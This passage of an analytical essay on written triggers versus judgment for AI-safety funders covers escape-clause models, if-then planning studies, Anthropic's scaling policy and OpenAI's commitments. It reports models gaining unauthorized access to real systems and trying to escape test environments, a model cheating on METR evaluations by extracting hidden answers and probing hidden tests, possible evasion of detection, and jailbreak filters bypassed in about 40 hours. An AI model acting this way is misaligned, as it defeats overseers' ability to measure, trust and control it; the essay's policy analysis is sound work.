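| Bias (b) | Rule | Judgment | Clause, impartial adjudicator | Clause, funder decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 580 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
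| 20 | 580 | 400 | 260 | 580 |
| 30 | 580 | 900 | 360 | 990 |

With a bias of 10, plain judgment does better than all the alternatives. The funder is unbiased enough to invoke the clause exactly when an impartial adjudicator would, but the 500 it pays each time is more than the clause is worth. Judgment and the impartially run clause do equally well at a bias of 15. The plain rule does better than judgment only when the bias exceeds about 24. At a flat cost of 500, a clause that the funder invokes for itself does worse than plain judgment at every level of bias.

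An organization that can't find an impartial adjudicator can instead set different penalties for going above and below x, much as Obstfeld's policymaker faces different penalties for raising and lowering the currency. Suppose the bias is back at 20 and the funder faces a penalty of 1,000 for going above x and 500 for going below it. The funder then invokes the clause only for large surprises, and the average loss is 310. The organization could also make the penalty personal, for example by requiring a public explanation that embarrasses the director but doesn't hold up the organization's work. With a personal penalty of 500, the funder still invokes the clause too often, but the penalty no longer counts as a loss to the mission, and the average loss falls to 280.

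A ceiling in the spirit of Amador and colleagues also needs no adjudicator. If the funder can move any amount up to 20 points above x, the average loss is 330, less than under judgment or the plain rule. A funder that tends to react too little would need a floor instead. To choose between a ceiling and a floor, a funder has to know whether it tends to react too much or too little. A funder that sets two different costs has to know this too.

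An escape clause can discourage misuse by deliberately wasting something whenever it is used, which economists call money burning. Amador and colleagues thought they had identified conditions that ruled it out of the best arrangement. Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”* corrected two of their results and showed that the best arrangement sometimes does include money burning.

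The model also assumes that the drafters had no bias when they wrote x. If they already had the same bias of 20, the rule would move x + 20, and the average loss would be 980, far worse than judgment. A written rule helps only if people judge better when they write it than when they apply it. This is plausible if staff are afraid to close a programme run by colleagues, since the fear grows as the date approaches. It is much less plausible if the whole staff share a mistaken view of AI, because they would have written that view into the plan.

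No organization knows its own bias, b. A dated plan records x, and the budget later shows what the organization actually moved, but the difference between them is u + b, the surprise plus the bias. Outsiders who compared Coefficient Giving's March letter with its September post, for example, couldn't tell how much of the change was a sensible response to news. Over many decisions, the surprises should roughly cancel out and the average difference should approach b. But with surprises as large as those in the example, the average of nine decisions would typically still be off by 8 points, and a funder may not make nine large changes of strategy in a decade.

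That slow learning weakens another argument for waiting. Some economists treat the choice between rules and discretion like an investment decision, in which delay has value because a government that keeps its discretion today can still adopt a rule tomorrow. But a funder that waits without writing anything down learns nothing about its bias in the meantime. If it writes a private plan that it is free to ignore, it can still adopt a rule later, and it starts building a record from which to learn about that bias.

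### Experiments on if-then planning

Psychologists have tested if-then plans, mostly on individuals. They call a plan of the form "if situation Y arises, I will do X" an implementation intention, and compare it with a goal intention, which states only what the person wants to achieve. *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 independent tests with more than 8,000 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.65, meaning that people with such plans scored on average 0.65 standard deviations higher on goal achievement than people without them. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan does better than about 74% of the people without one.

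A later and much larger meta-analysis, of 642 tests, found effect sizes between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the type of outcome. At the low end, the average person with a plan does better than about 61% of people without one. The effects were larger when plans were explicitly if-then, when people were highly motivated and when they rehearsed the plan. A board that approves an if-then clause and then files it away is sure to meet only the first of these conditions.

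Most of these studies concern people who want to do something but don't get round to it. The plan ties the action to a cue, so that they notice when to act and do so with little further thought. A funder watching for METR's next figure is unlikely to miss it, and is more likely to have trouble because staff disagree about what the figure means. But groups do have trouble acting on their decisions. Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer (2012) argue in *Collective Action Control by Goals and Plans* that a group may fail to act even when its members are committed to the goal, know what to do and are able to do it.

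The same three psychologists later ran experiments closer to a funder's situation. *Attenuating the Escalation of Commitment to a Faltering Project in Decision-Making Groups* (Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer, 2015) examines why groups keep paying for a project that is going badly. In the first experiment, 117 students in groups of three played a city council committee responsible for building a kindergarten. They decided three times how much of a €250,000 or €350,000 budget to invest. The news was entirely good before the first decision, mixed before the second and mostly bad before the third, when the committee learned, for example, that there was oil in the sandbox.

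Every group adopted the goal of making the best investment decision in each round, and all of them intended to judge the project as neutral observers who weren't responsible for earlier decisions. In 21 groups, members expressed this second intention only as something they wanted to do. The other 18 groups made it an if-then plan: if they were about to make an investment decision, then they would take the neutral view.

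Groups with and without if-then plans invested similar shares of the budget in the first round. After the news worsened, the groups with plans cut their investment, while those without plans invested somewhat more than at the start, though the increase was too small to rule out chance. The difference in response accounted for about 18% of the variation that other factors left unexplained (a partial eta squared of 0.176). The experiment is therefore better evidence that the plans led groups to cut back than that groups without them escalated.

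A second experiment, with 138 students in 46 groups, added a control condition with no stated goal and let groups invest any amount. Wieber and colleagues also told participants that spending less would only slow the project down, which made moderate spending more clearly the right choice. After bad news, groups with if-then plans kept their investment moderate, while groups with only a goal escalated as much as the control groups.

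The German Research Foundation's *A critical evaluation of different interventions against escalation of commitment* describes a project, begun in 2012 and led by the psychologist Stefan Schulz-Hardt, which pointed out that stopping was the right answer in all previous experiments of this kind. A method that simply made people more cautious would therefore have looked successful, even though it might lead them to abandon a project that would have recovered from early setbacks. Wieber and colleagues' kindergarten experiment has the same limitation, since nothing in it rewarded a group for persevering. For a funder that makes long bets on research, abandoning good projects early could do as much harm as keeping bad ones.

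A student committee also differs from a board. The participants received €13 or course credit, had only just named their group, and spent about three or four minutes reading each round of news. They had no colleagues to dismiss and no donors to answer to. They used their plans within the same session, whereas a board may wait two years for its trigger, by which time some of the members who agreed to the plan will have left. Curseu, Schruijer and Fodor studied escalation in 233 professionals who had managed projects (*Decision rules, escalation of commitment and sensitivity to framing in group decision-making*), but they compared ways of reaching a group decision and did not test if-then plans.

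The students planned only to look at the project in a certain way before using their own judgment, not to cut the budget by a set amount. In the worked example, such a plan would reduce the bias, b, and leave the choice of amount free. Reducing b from 20 to 10 cuts the loss under judgment from 400 to 100, which is lower than the loss under either version of the escape clause at any bias shown in the table. A funder could write a clause of this type, requiring someone who approved none of the current grants to draft the new budget if the trigger fires. The psychologist Barry Staw had earlier made a similar but more drastic proposal, to take later decisions about a project away from the people who started it.

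## What binding commitments did at Anthropic

The student committees used their if-then plans for one session. Anthropic worked under one for almost two and a half years and has published each version with its reasons for the changes. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is therefore the most fully documented test of written triggers at an organization with stated safety aims. But Anthropic is also under heavy commercial pressure. It raised $65 billion from investors this year, and if it pauses, its customers can go to OpenAI or Google.

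### The design of 2023

Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, an if-then plan that tied safeguards to model capabilities, in September 2023. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic (2026) recounts that it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, because protections for models several generations away were hard to specify. If a model reached a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, the policy implied that Anthropic would pause training and release until they were.

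Anthropic hoped this prospect would make staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching anything, and that other companies would write similar policies, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did within months. It also expected each threshold to yield evidence it could show governments. It thought it probably couldn't meet the highest levels alone, and hoped governments would have seen the danger by then.

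Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, with its policy as his main job. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which gives his own view, not the company's, he says a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. He quotes an escape clause METR proposed in 2023, which would have let a developer continue if it believed its rivals' progress posed unacceptable risks and had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

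Anthropic widened its own escape clause over time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, reports that the first version of the policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, required only that another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic put this in a footnote, and Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting readers who thought the pause commitment was binding.

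The company also loosened other parts of the plan. The change log in the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that in October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance and required staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. One former trigger, a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without help, became a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing and faster preparation. In March 2025 the company dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below.

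Some of these changes look sensible, since the best tests change quickly. Together, though, they resemble the gradual loosening that people fear from unwritten standards. But Anthropic dated and explained each step, so anyone can follow how the policy changed.

### What the policy got people to do

Karnofsky's best evidence for written commitments is Anthropic's work on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving help its developer has tried to block. The ASL-3 standard required strong resistance to jailbreaks that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's researchers built classifiers, separate filters that check a model's inputs and outputs, and Karnofsky says they prioritized this work largely because of the RSP.

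Building the filters was only part of the job. Engineers had to fit them into the systems that serve customers and keep their running costs low. Other staff handled complaints about harmless requests that the filters blocked, decided on customers' requests for exemptions, and made sure that partners selling the models elsewhere used the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. The RSP gave them a declared company goal, and Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer who met regularly with the departments involved. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic wouldn't have reached the same level of protection without something very like the RSP, but he is much less sure that the result was worth the effort.

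Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted that Anthropic's ASL-3 protections made much difference. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he estimated that about ten hours of work would break the protections on basically any model. His example involved a chemical weapon that Anthropic had placed outside the scope of ASL-3. A member of the team behind that example wrote that the team later got past the biological filters too, in roughly 40 person-hours, and that the hole was patched after they reported it. Habryka acknowledged that he might be wrong. Forty hours is a short delay for a serious attacker, though attackers who need many attempts are easier to catch.

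Karnofsky describes a smaller benefit that other organizations could easily copy. When Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect, it wrote a report for its board and the public on why it believed it met the standard. Since then, when someone has proposed weakening a filter or granting an exemption, colleagues have often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. The report doesn't forbid such changes, but it makes people consider them more carefully.

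Security went less well. Employees disagreed about whether ASL-3 required preventing even a skilled engineer with authorized access from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Karnofsky thinks the stricter reading was unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic probably met the easier one even without some of its most prominent new measures. He also worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from dull, general security work.

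On 14 May 2025, Anthropic settled the question by changing the text. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the standard, and now it excluded all sophisticated insiders. It argued that the biological threat it was concerned about required many people to have access to an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to give them that access. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic put the standard into effect that same month, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have found the argument as persuasive if the standard had been a year away from taking effect.

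### The grey zone

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed a low risk of helping to produce weapons. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but passing them doesn't show that a novice could make anything, so Anthropic sought stronger evidence by supporting a large randomized trial in a laboratory. More than nine months after the activation, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

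Karnofsky calls this gap the "grey zone", where a developer can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. He had expected a single line that a company would cross early enough to prevent serious harm but late enough to persuade governments to act. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine such a line.

The wording of a trigger decides what happens when the evidence is unclear. In May 2025, Anthropic met the trigger of a rule that required safeguards once it could no longer show that the risk was low. If the rule had required proof that the risk was high, it would still not have applied in February 2026. Anthropic could accept the cautious wording because, by its own account, the ASL-3 safeguards were a reasonable burden. A pause of months or years on the same evidence would have been much harder to accept.

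The grey zone also undermines METR's escape clause. To invoke it, a company would have to declare that its own systems posed immediate catastrophic risks, which it could not prove in the grey zone. Karnofsky expects that invoking the clause in today's political climate would not alarm anyone or prompt any action, and would teach other developers that they could drop their commitments as soon as these became inconvenient.

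### Targets out of reach

The RSP said little about ASL-4 and ASL-5, but people generally took them to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. RAND, a research organization, has judged that its own highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no plausible way to reach that kind of protection in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He didn't think Anthropic should do either while its competitors carried on.

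He says the target was so distant that teams lost the urgency that had driven the ASL-3 work. They could either gamble on projects that would probably fail or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline wouldn't come soon.

The rule also put pressure on the people who assessed risk, because the company might have to stop if they declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous capability, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments, but outsiders mostly have to take his word for this. He was an employee and the main advocate of the change, and he is married to one of Anthropic's founders. One commenter was astonished that so few critics had mentioned the money at stake.

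Even so, his account is more credible at this point because it goes against his employer's interest. It also shows a problem that the worked example left out. In that example, the penalty for departing from the rule discouraged misuse, whereas people at Anthropic had a reason not to admit that the trigger had fired, because admitting it carried a penalty.

Karnofsky concludes that a public goal works best when it is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. Resistance to jailbreaks was ambitious and proved achievable. Some readers took ASL-3 security to be achievable but undemanding, while others thought it required more than was achievable. The higher security levels were far from achievable. He compares this to running five kilometres, which he does faster when trying to beat his own record than when trying to beat the world record.

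A goal is robustly beneficial if people will still be glad to have pursued it after circumstances change. This is the hardest test to apply, because every commitment looks beneficial to the people drafting it. For each commitment in the new policy, Anthropic's staff asked when they might regret making it because something else had become more important. Karnofsky admits that he and the other original authors had instead asked what would make the risk low, written that down, and assumed that companies would object to anything impossible and could easily revise the text later.

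### Version 3.0 and its critics

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the implied promise to pause unilaterally. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors, such as maintaining its ASL-3 protections, from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Security against state attackers moved to the second category. Anthropic also promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that are explicitly not "hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it considers its models' risks justified.

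Habryka's main complaint was that people had believed the RSP was binding. He wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company, and that he should hold the company to the thresholds. He quoted an exchange with Evan Hubinger, a researcher there. Hubinger replied that he had been answering a question about whether the policy stated when Anthropic would pause, which it did, and had not said that the text would never change. Habryka was unconvinced, and argued that a company that can rewrite a promise whenever it likes hasn't committed itself to anything.

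Another commenter compared the policy to nuclear deterrence. The purpose of such a commitment is to change what others do beforehand, so the company has to be ready to keep it even when doing so is painful. It was already clear in 2023 that competitors would make a pause unattractive. If Anthropic gives way for that reason, the commitment fails in the situation it was meant for. Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example has the same structure. Karnofsky doubts that a firmer promise would have restrained anyone, because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

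The charge that Anthropic dropped its commitment once it became burdensome is partly right. The company kept the ASL-3 commitment, which took a great deal of work. It dropped the commitment on higher levels before any model had definitely triggered it, because it could see that keeping it would be burdensome. Karnofsky had pushed for the change since February 2025. He argues that an early, open revision was better than one at the last possible moment, and that a year-long process hardly shows that the company can revise its policy at will. Still, nobody outside Anthropic could stop the change. The RSP bound the company to burdens it was willing to accept, and the difficulty of changing the text delayed the revision by about a year.

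Some people may have relied on the stronger reading. One commenter said people had based career decisions on it. Habryka recalled others who assumed Anthropic's models would be safe from Chinese theft because the company had committed to protecting them from it, and planned their own strategy accordingly. He had told them that level of security was unachievable. Karnofsky accepted that such complaints probably had some truth, but had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom.

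Critics also object that a flexible policy lets a company do nothing, and Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the text forces a company to write a good Roadmap or an informative Risk Report. He hopes that outsiders will compare what different companies publish and shame those that do worse. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that the policy requires outside review only under narrow conditions. One commenter argued that if the prospect of a pause tempted Anthropic to understate risk, this was a reason to doubt that it could govern itself, yet Anthropic had responded by removing the pause. Karnofsky answered that he had meant the psychological pressure anyone feels about admitting a mistake, not pressure from executives.

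Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted it. As they saw it, Anthropic could keep its promise and fall behind, keep it on paper and use the escape clause, or drop it openly. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought the company was likely to pause.

### The pause of summer 2026

Within six months Anthropic did pause some of its work. On 30 July 2026 it reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside evaluator's test environment had internet access by mistake. Days later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that another Anthropic model had taken unauthorized actions online during the institute's tests.

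Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, in response, the company suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly suspended its own. For several weeks it also stopped using the riskier environments for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. It used the time to build a filter that detects and blocks a model's attempts to escape its test environment. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, though some environments were still on hold.

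The RSP did not require any of this. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, commits Anthropic to delaying development or deployment in only two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could replace its entire research staff or help to roughly double the pace of AI progress. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead over everyone else. The second is when every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. In all other cases, the company says only that it "would strongly consider" pausing. In its account of the summer pause, Anthropic cites no rule that required it. This finding covers only the RSP, because Anthropic deals with its legal duties in separate documents.

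The old policy probably wouldn't have required the pause either. It was triggered by capabilities rather than incidents, and it listed cyber operations only as something to keep assessing. A trigger based on Anthropic's safety audits would have failed too, because Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. A much cruder clause would have worked, such as one requiring Anthropic to stop the relevant training whenever a model breaks into an outside system.

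So judgment led Anthropic to pause when no threshold required it, which supports Karnofsky's case for flexibility. But this was a fairly easy test. The pause was partial, and Anthropic chose its scope and decided when to end it. The company started looking for such incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed one of its own. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks in August (Nolan, 2026), so Anthropic was not pausing while its main rival continued at full speed. The episode doesn't show what Anthropic would do if a pause lasted a year and no other company joined it.

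Anthropic relied partly on written rules to decide when to resume work, both then and earlier in the year, though it had used judgment to decide when to interrupt it. In April, after finding that it was producing training environments faster than it could check them, it froze all changes to them for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated each one only after fixing it. The same spring, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its previous work.

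### What carries over to a nonprofit or funder

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pause, the fear of losing ground to competitors, doesn't apply to funders. Most funders also don't risk promising something impossible. They can always move a fifth of a budget if there are good groups to receive it, whereas nobody yet knows how to keep a determined state from stealing a model. Anthropic's success with jailbreaks is only partly relevant to funders, because it depended on getting many departments to cooperate, and a foundation with thirty employees may need only a meeting to do that.

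Funders do face the same grey zone. Under the invented 24-hour clause, a funder could easily have faced a model this year whose time horizon was neither clearly above nor clearly below the threshold. The clause should cover that case. It might move 5% of the budget when METR can no longer rule out a 24-hour time horizon, and the other 15% when METR's central estimate passes 24 hours. The first step is modest enough to take on weak evidence, as ASL-3 was for Anthropic.

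The people who interpret the evidence face pressure here too, though it is milder. A programme officer whose grants would end if the trigger fired has a reason to find the measurement unconvincing. A large penalty for ignoring the plan won't remove that reason, and may strengthen it if the same officer decides whether the trigger has fired.

Grantees can also misread a plan, as some of Anthropic's audience did. A research group that believes a funder's published clause may hire people or turn down other money because of it. If the board can rewrite the clause by a simple vote, the clause should say so, and so should staff who describe the plan to grantees. Karnofsky keeps a private document on the circumstances that would justify a unilateral pause, but has very little confidence that he could turn it into a sound commitment. A funder with similar doubts could keep its list of conditions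 for changing strategy private at first.

The easiest practice to borrow may be writing down how an interruption will end. A funder that stops renewing long-run research grants after alarming news could state the same day what would lead it to resume and by when it will decide. Staff would then know what they were waiting for, and the pause would be less likely to become permanent just because nobody reviewed it.

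## Who decides whether a trigger has fired

In June 2026, a funder that had adopted the hypothetical 24-hour clause would have had to decide whether its trigger had fired. METR (2026) had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and published three very different estimates of the model's 50% time horizon.

The estimates differ because the model often cheated. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. It also put exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what hidden tests would check. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software setup.

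| How METR treats cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Above 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The highest is far outside the range its tasks can measure, and discarding the runs in which the model cheated leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the lowest figure would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

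The clause applies when METR "publishes" a time horizon above 24 hours for any model. METR published two such estimates, so a director who wants to move money into policy could honestly say that the trigger has fired. Another who wants to protect research could just as honestly reply that METR's standard method gives 11.3 hours. Adding "by METR's standard method" to the clause would have settled the matter, but the drafter would have had to foresee that cheating could change the result so much. Naming the version of the measure would not have been enough, because all three estimates use the same set of tasks.

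An adjudicator could also ask what the clause was for. If the funder wanted to know when AI might take over AI research, METR's post addressed that more directly. METR believed from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, and it did not think the model could fully automate AI research. On that reading, the trigger had not fired. A model that cheats and conceals it may strengthen the case for policy work whatever its time horizon, but that is an argument for changing the clause, and the board should hear it separately.

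### How sure the adjudicator must be

OpenAI also had to judge unclear evidence that summer. Its Preparedness Framework is the policy it uses to decide when a model is safe to release. On 7 August it said it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had reached the framework's Critical level for cyber capability. It paused some of its work on the model. By early September it had decided that Astra was at that level.

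"Cannot rule out" is a low standard of proof. Under the same standard, a funder could treat the 24-hour clause as met once the upper end of METR's interval is above 24 hours. A stricter funder could wait until the central estimate, or even the lower end, is above 24 hours.

| Standard of proof | Figure that must exceed 24 hours | Cheating runs count as failures | METR discards cheating runs |
|---|---|---|---|
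| Cannot rule it out | Upper end of the interval | Fires (40) | Fires (11,400) |
| More likely than not | Central estimate | Does not fire (11.3) | Fires (71) |
| Clearly shown | Lower end of the interval | Does not fire (5) | Does not fire (13) |

For these two readings, the dispute about cheating affects the answer only if the standard is "more likely than not". A funder that had written down either of the other standards would not have needed to resolve it.

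The right standard depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let F be the harm from moving the money when the funder shouldn't have (a false alarm), and M the harm from failing to move it when the funder should have (a missed change). If p is the probability that the time horizon is really above 24 hours, moving the money has the lower expected harm when pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently when p > F/(F + M). The cut-off is 50% if the two mistakes are equally harmful, and 20% if a missed change is four times as harmful as a false alarm.

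If we treat a 95% interval as a rough statement of probability, there is a 2.5% chance that the true value lies above its upper end. Acting whenever the upper end reaches the threshold therefore makes sense only if a miss is about 39 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer might well accept that ratio for a model that could help attackers shut down a hospital. A funder would have trouble defending it for a decision about a fifth of its budget, because both research and policy do some good. Requiring the lower end to pass the threshold implies that a false alarm is about 39 times as bad as a miss, which is just as hard to defend.

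One can also roughly estimate p from METR's intervals by assuming that the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The chance that the time horizon exceeds 24 hours is then about 12% if METR counts cheating runs as failures and about 89% if it discards them. An adjudicator who found the two treatments equally reasonable would estimate about 50%. That estimate would not help a funder with a 50% cut-off decide, but a funder with a 20% cut-off should act.

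A trigger can have a lower standard when the change it sets off is easy to reverse. The first step of the two-step clause requires only that METR can't rule out 24 hours. Under that clause, the funder would have moved the first 5% in June on either reading, and only the remaining 15% would have been in dispute.

But a trigger with a low standard can be very hard to switch off. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed. If later models show far fewer faults, METR may become more worried, because those models could have learned to evade detection. It says nobody can check this with ordinary pre-release tests, because doing so would take deep access to the developer's systems. A plan that applies whenever experts can't rule out hidden misalignment might therefore never stop applying, however well the models behave.

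OpenAI's low standard gave it a few weeks' warning, but it had written little about how to use that time. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups that monitor OpenAI's legal commitments, reports that the Preparedness Framework specified no safeguards for models at the Critical level. OpenAI had said it would add them before any model reached that level. It still hadn't updated the framework when it rated Astra Critical, and the campaigners complain that it was improvising its protections. OpenAI had already restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

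### A clause that names no judge

OpenAI has another commitment whose trigger is much harder to judge. In its Charter, published in 2018 when it was still a nonprofit, OpenAI worries that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited this clause as one of the ways OpenAI's structure aligned its incentives with a good outcome.

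In March 2026, critics argued that the trigger had fired and that OpenAI should stand down. They are right only if AGI is likely within two years, another developer is closer to it than OpenAI, and that developer deserves help. Much of the evidence on timing comes from OpenAI's own leaders. Not For Private Gain cites a later interview in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, predicted that OpenAI would have what he considers AGI inside the company before 2027. Anthropic is an obvious candidate for the other developer because it has stated safety aims and some of the strongest models. However, Anthropic had dropped its implied promise to pause only weeks before, and OpenAI could cite that as a reason to doubt how safety-conscious Anthropic was.

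The words "before we do" cause more trouble. Altman's forecast suggests that AGI is near, but also that OpenAI will be the one to build it. A company that always expects to win the race will never think the clause applies, even if every rival is a year from AGI. The Charter also doesn't specify whose probability counts. OpenAI could use its own estimate, a rival's or an average of outside forecasts, and these could easily fall on different sides of 50%.

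OpenAI's website still carried the full Charter in August 2026, including the clause, although some reports had suggested that the clause no longer existed. On 26 April, Altman (2026) set out five principles for the company in *Our principles*, and ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* concluded that OpenAI had removed the commitment entirely. The new document does leave it out. In the closest passage, Altman expected periods in which OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. But he didn't mention or repeal the Charter, and he promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change. Not For Private Gain notes, however, that OpenAI has given little public indication of how it regards the obligation.

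OpenAI also has a legal reason to keep the Charter online. In October 2025 it restructured its business as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social mission) controlled by the original nonprofit. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI requires the new company to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company "will use to execute the Mission". Disputes under the agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

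That court could easily rule on whether OpenAI has published the Charter, but it would be much harder to get a ruling that a rival is close to AGI and that OpenAI must help it. The state and OpenAI are the only parties to the agreement, so a rival developer couldn't enforce it. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) welcomed the requirement as a renewed commitment, but warned that the clause would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, where it does not appear. The clause's wording hasn't changed, but it has lost some of the legal support it had under the earlier structure, when, according to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*, the operating agreement of OpenAI's business put the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

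ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that Attorney General Rob Bonta cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". Those allegations concern how OpenAI handled its own models, whereas a claim under the stop-and-assist clause would also require a judgment about another developer's models.

Within OpenAI, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee is probably best placed to decide whether a trigger has fired. The agreement lets the committee halt a model's release even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it, and on safety matters its members may consider only the mission. OpenAI hasn't publicly explained what counts as a safety matter, so outsiders don't know whether the committee could order the company to stop competing.

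### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also depended on AGI, but both sides had a great deal of money at stake and a reason to argue about who would decide. Willison (2026) traces how the arrangement changed in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. In 2019, Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would lapse if OpenAI achieved AGI.

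OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had achieved AGI. The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and people could easily disagree about whether a system met that definition. Microsoft had accepted a trigger controlled by OpenAI, which stood to gain from an early declaration at Microsoft's expense.

According to documents that The Information described in December 2024, under a later agreement OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Accountants can measure profit, but somebody would still have had to forecast whether the systems could generate that much. The profit threshold was also a poor substitute for the definition, because a very popular product could earn that much while doing only a small part of the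 work people do.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This protected Microsoft against a false claim, but the panel could act only after OpenAI made a declaration, so OpenAI could have kept the contract going by saying nothing. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

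On 27 April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models now runs through 2032. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was dead. After trying a board, a profit figure and a panel as ways to decide whether AGI had been reached, the companies replaced the trigger with dates. The new terms were part of a wider renegotiation, so they don't prove that the panel would have failed, but with dates the companies don't have to agree on what AGI is.

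A funder could borrow two ideas from this history. It could let any board member refer a question to the adjudicator, so that staff can't prevent a ruling by failing to ask for one. It could also set a date on which the board must reconsider the budget even if nobody thinks the trigger has fired.

### Five possible adjudicators

A funder has similar options for who decides whether a trigger has fired. It could also leave the decision to an organization that publishes data, or to a forecasting platform, a website where many people estimate the chances of future events.

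| Adjudicator | What it can see | What it stands to gain or lose | How it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | All the internal files, and private conversations with developers | Its own programmes, colleagues and reputation | Reads unclear evidence in favour of the plan it already prefers |
| Board | Mostly what the executive shows it | Less attached to particular grants, but may have ties to staff or donors | Hears too late or defers to the executive |
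| Outside panel | Public evidence, and whatever others agree to disclose | Fees, future grants and friendships in a small field | Never gets the question, or lacks the evidence to answer it |
| Named data source | Its own measurements | Continued access to developers' models | Publishes several figures or none, or changes its method |
| Forecasting platform | Public information, pooled from many forecasters | Usually nothing that depends on the funder's budget | Has too few forecasters, or a badly worded question |

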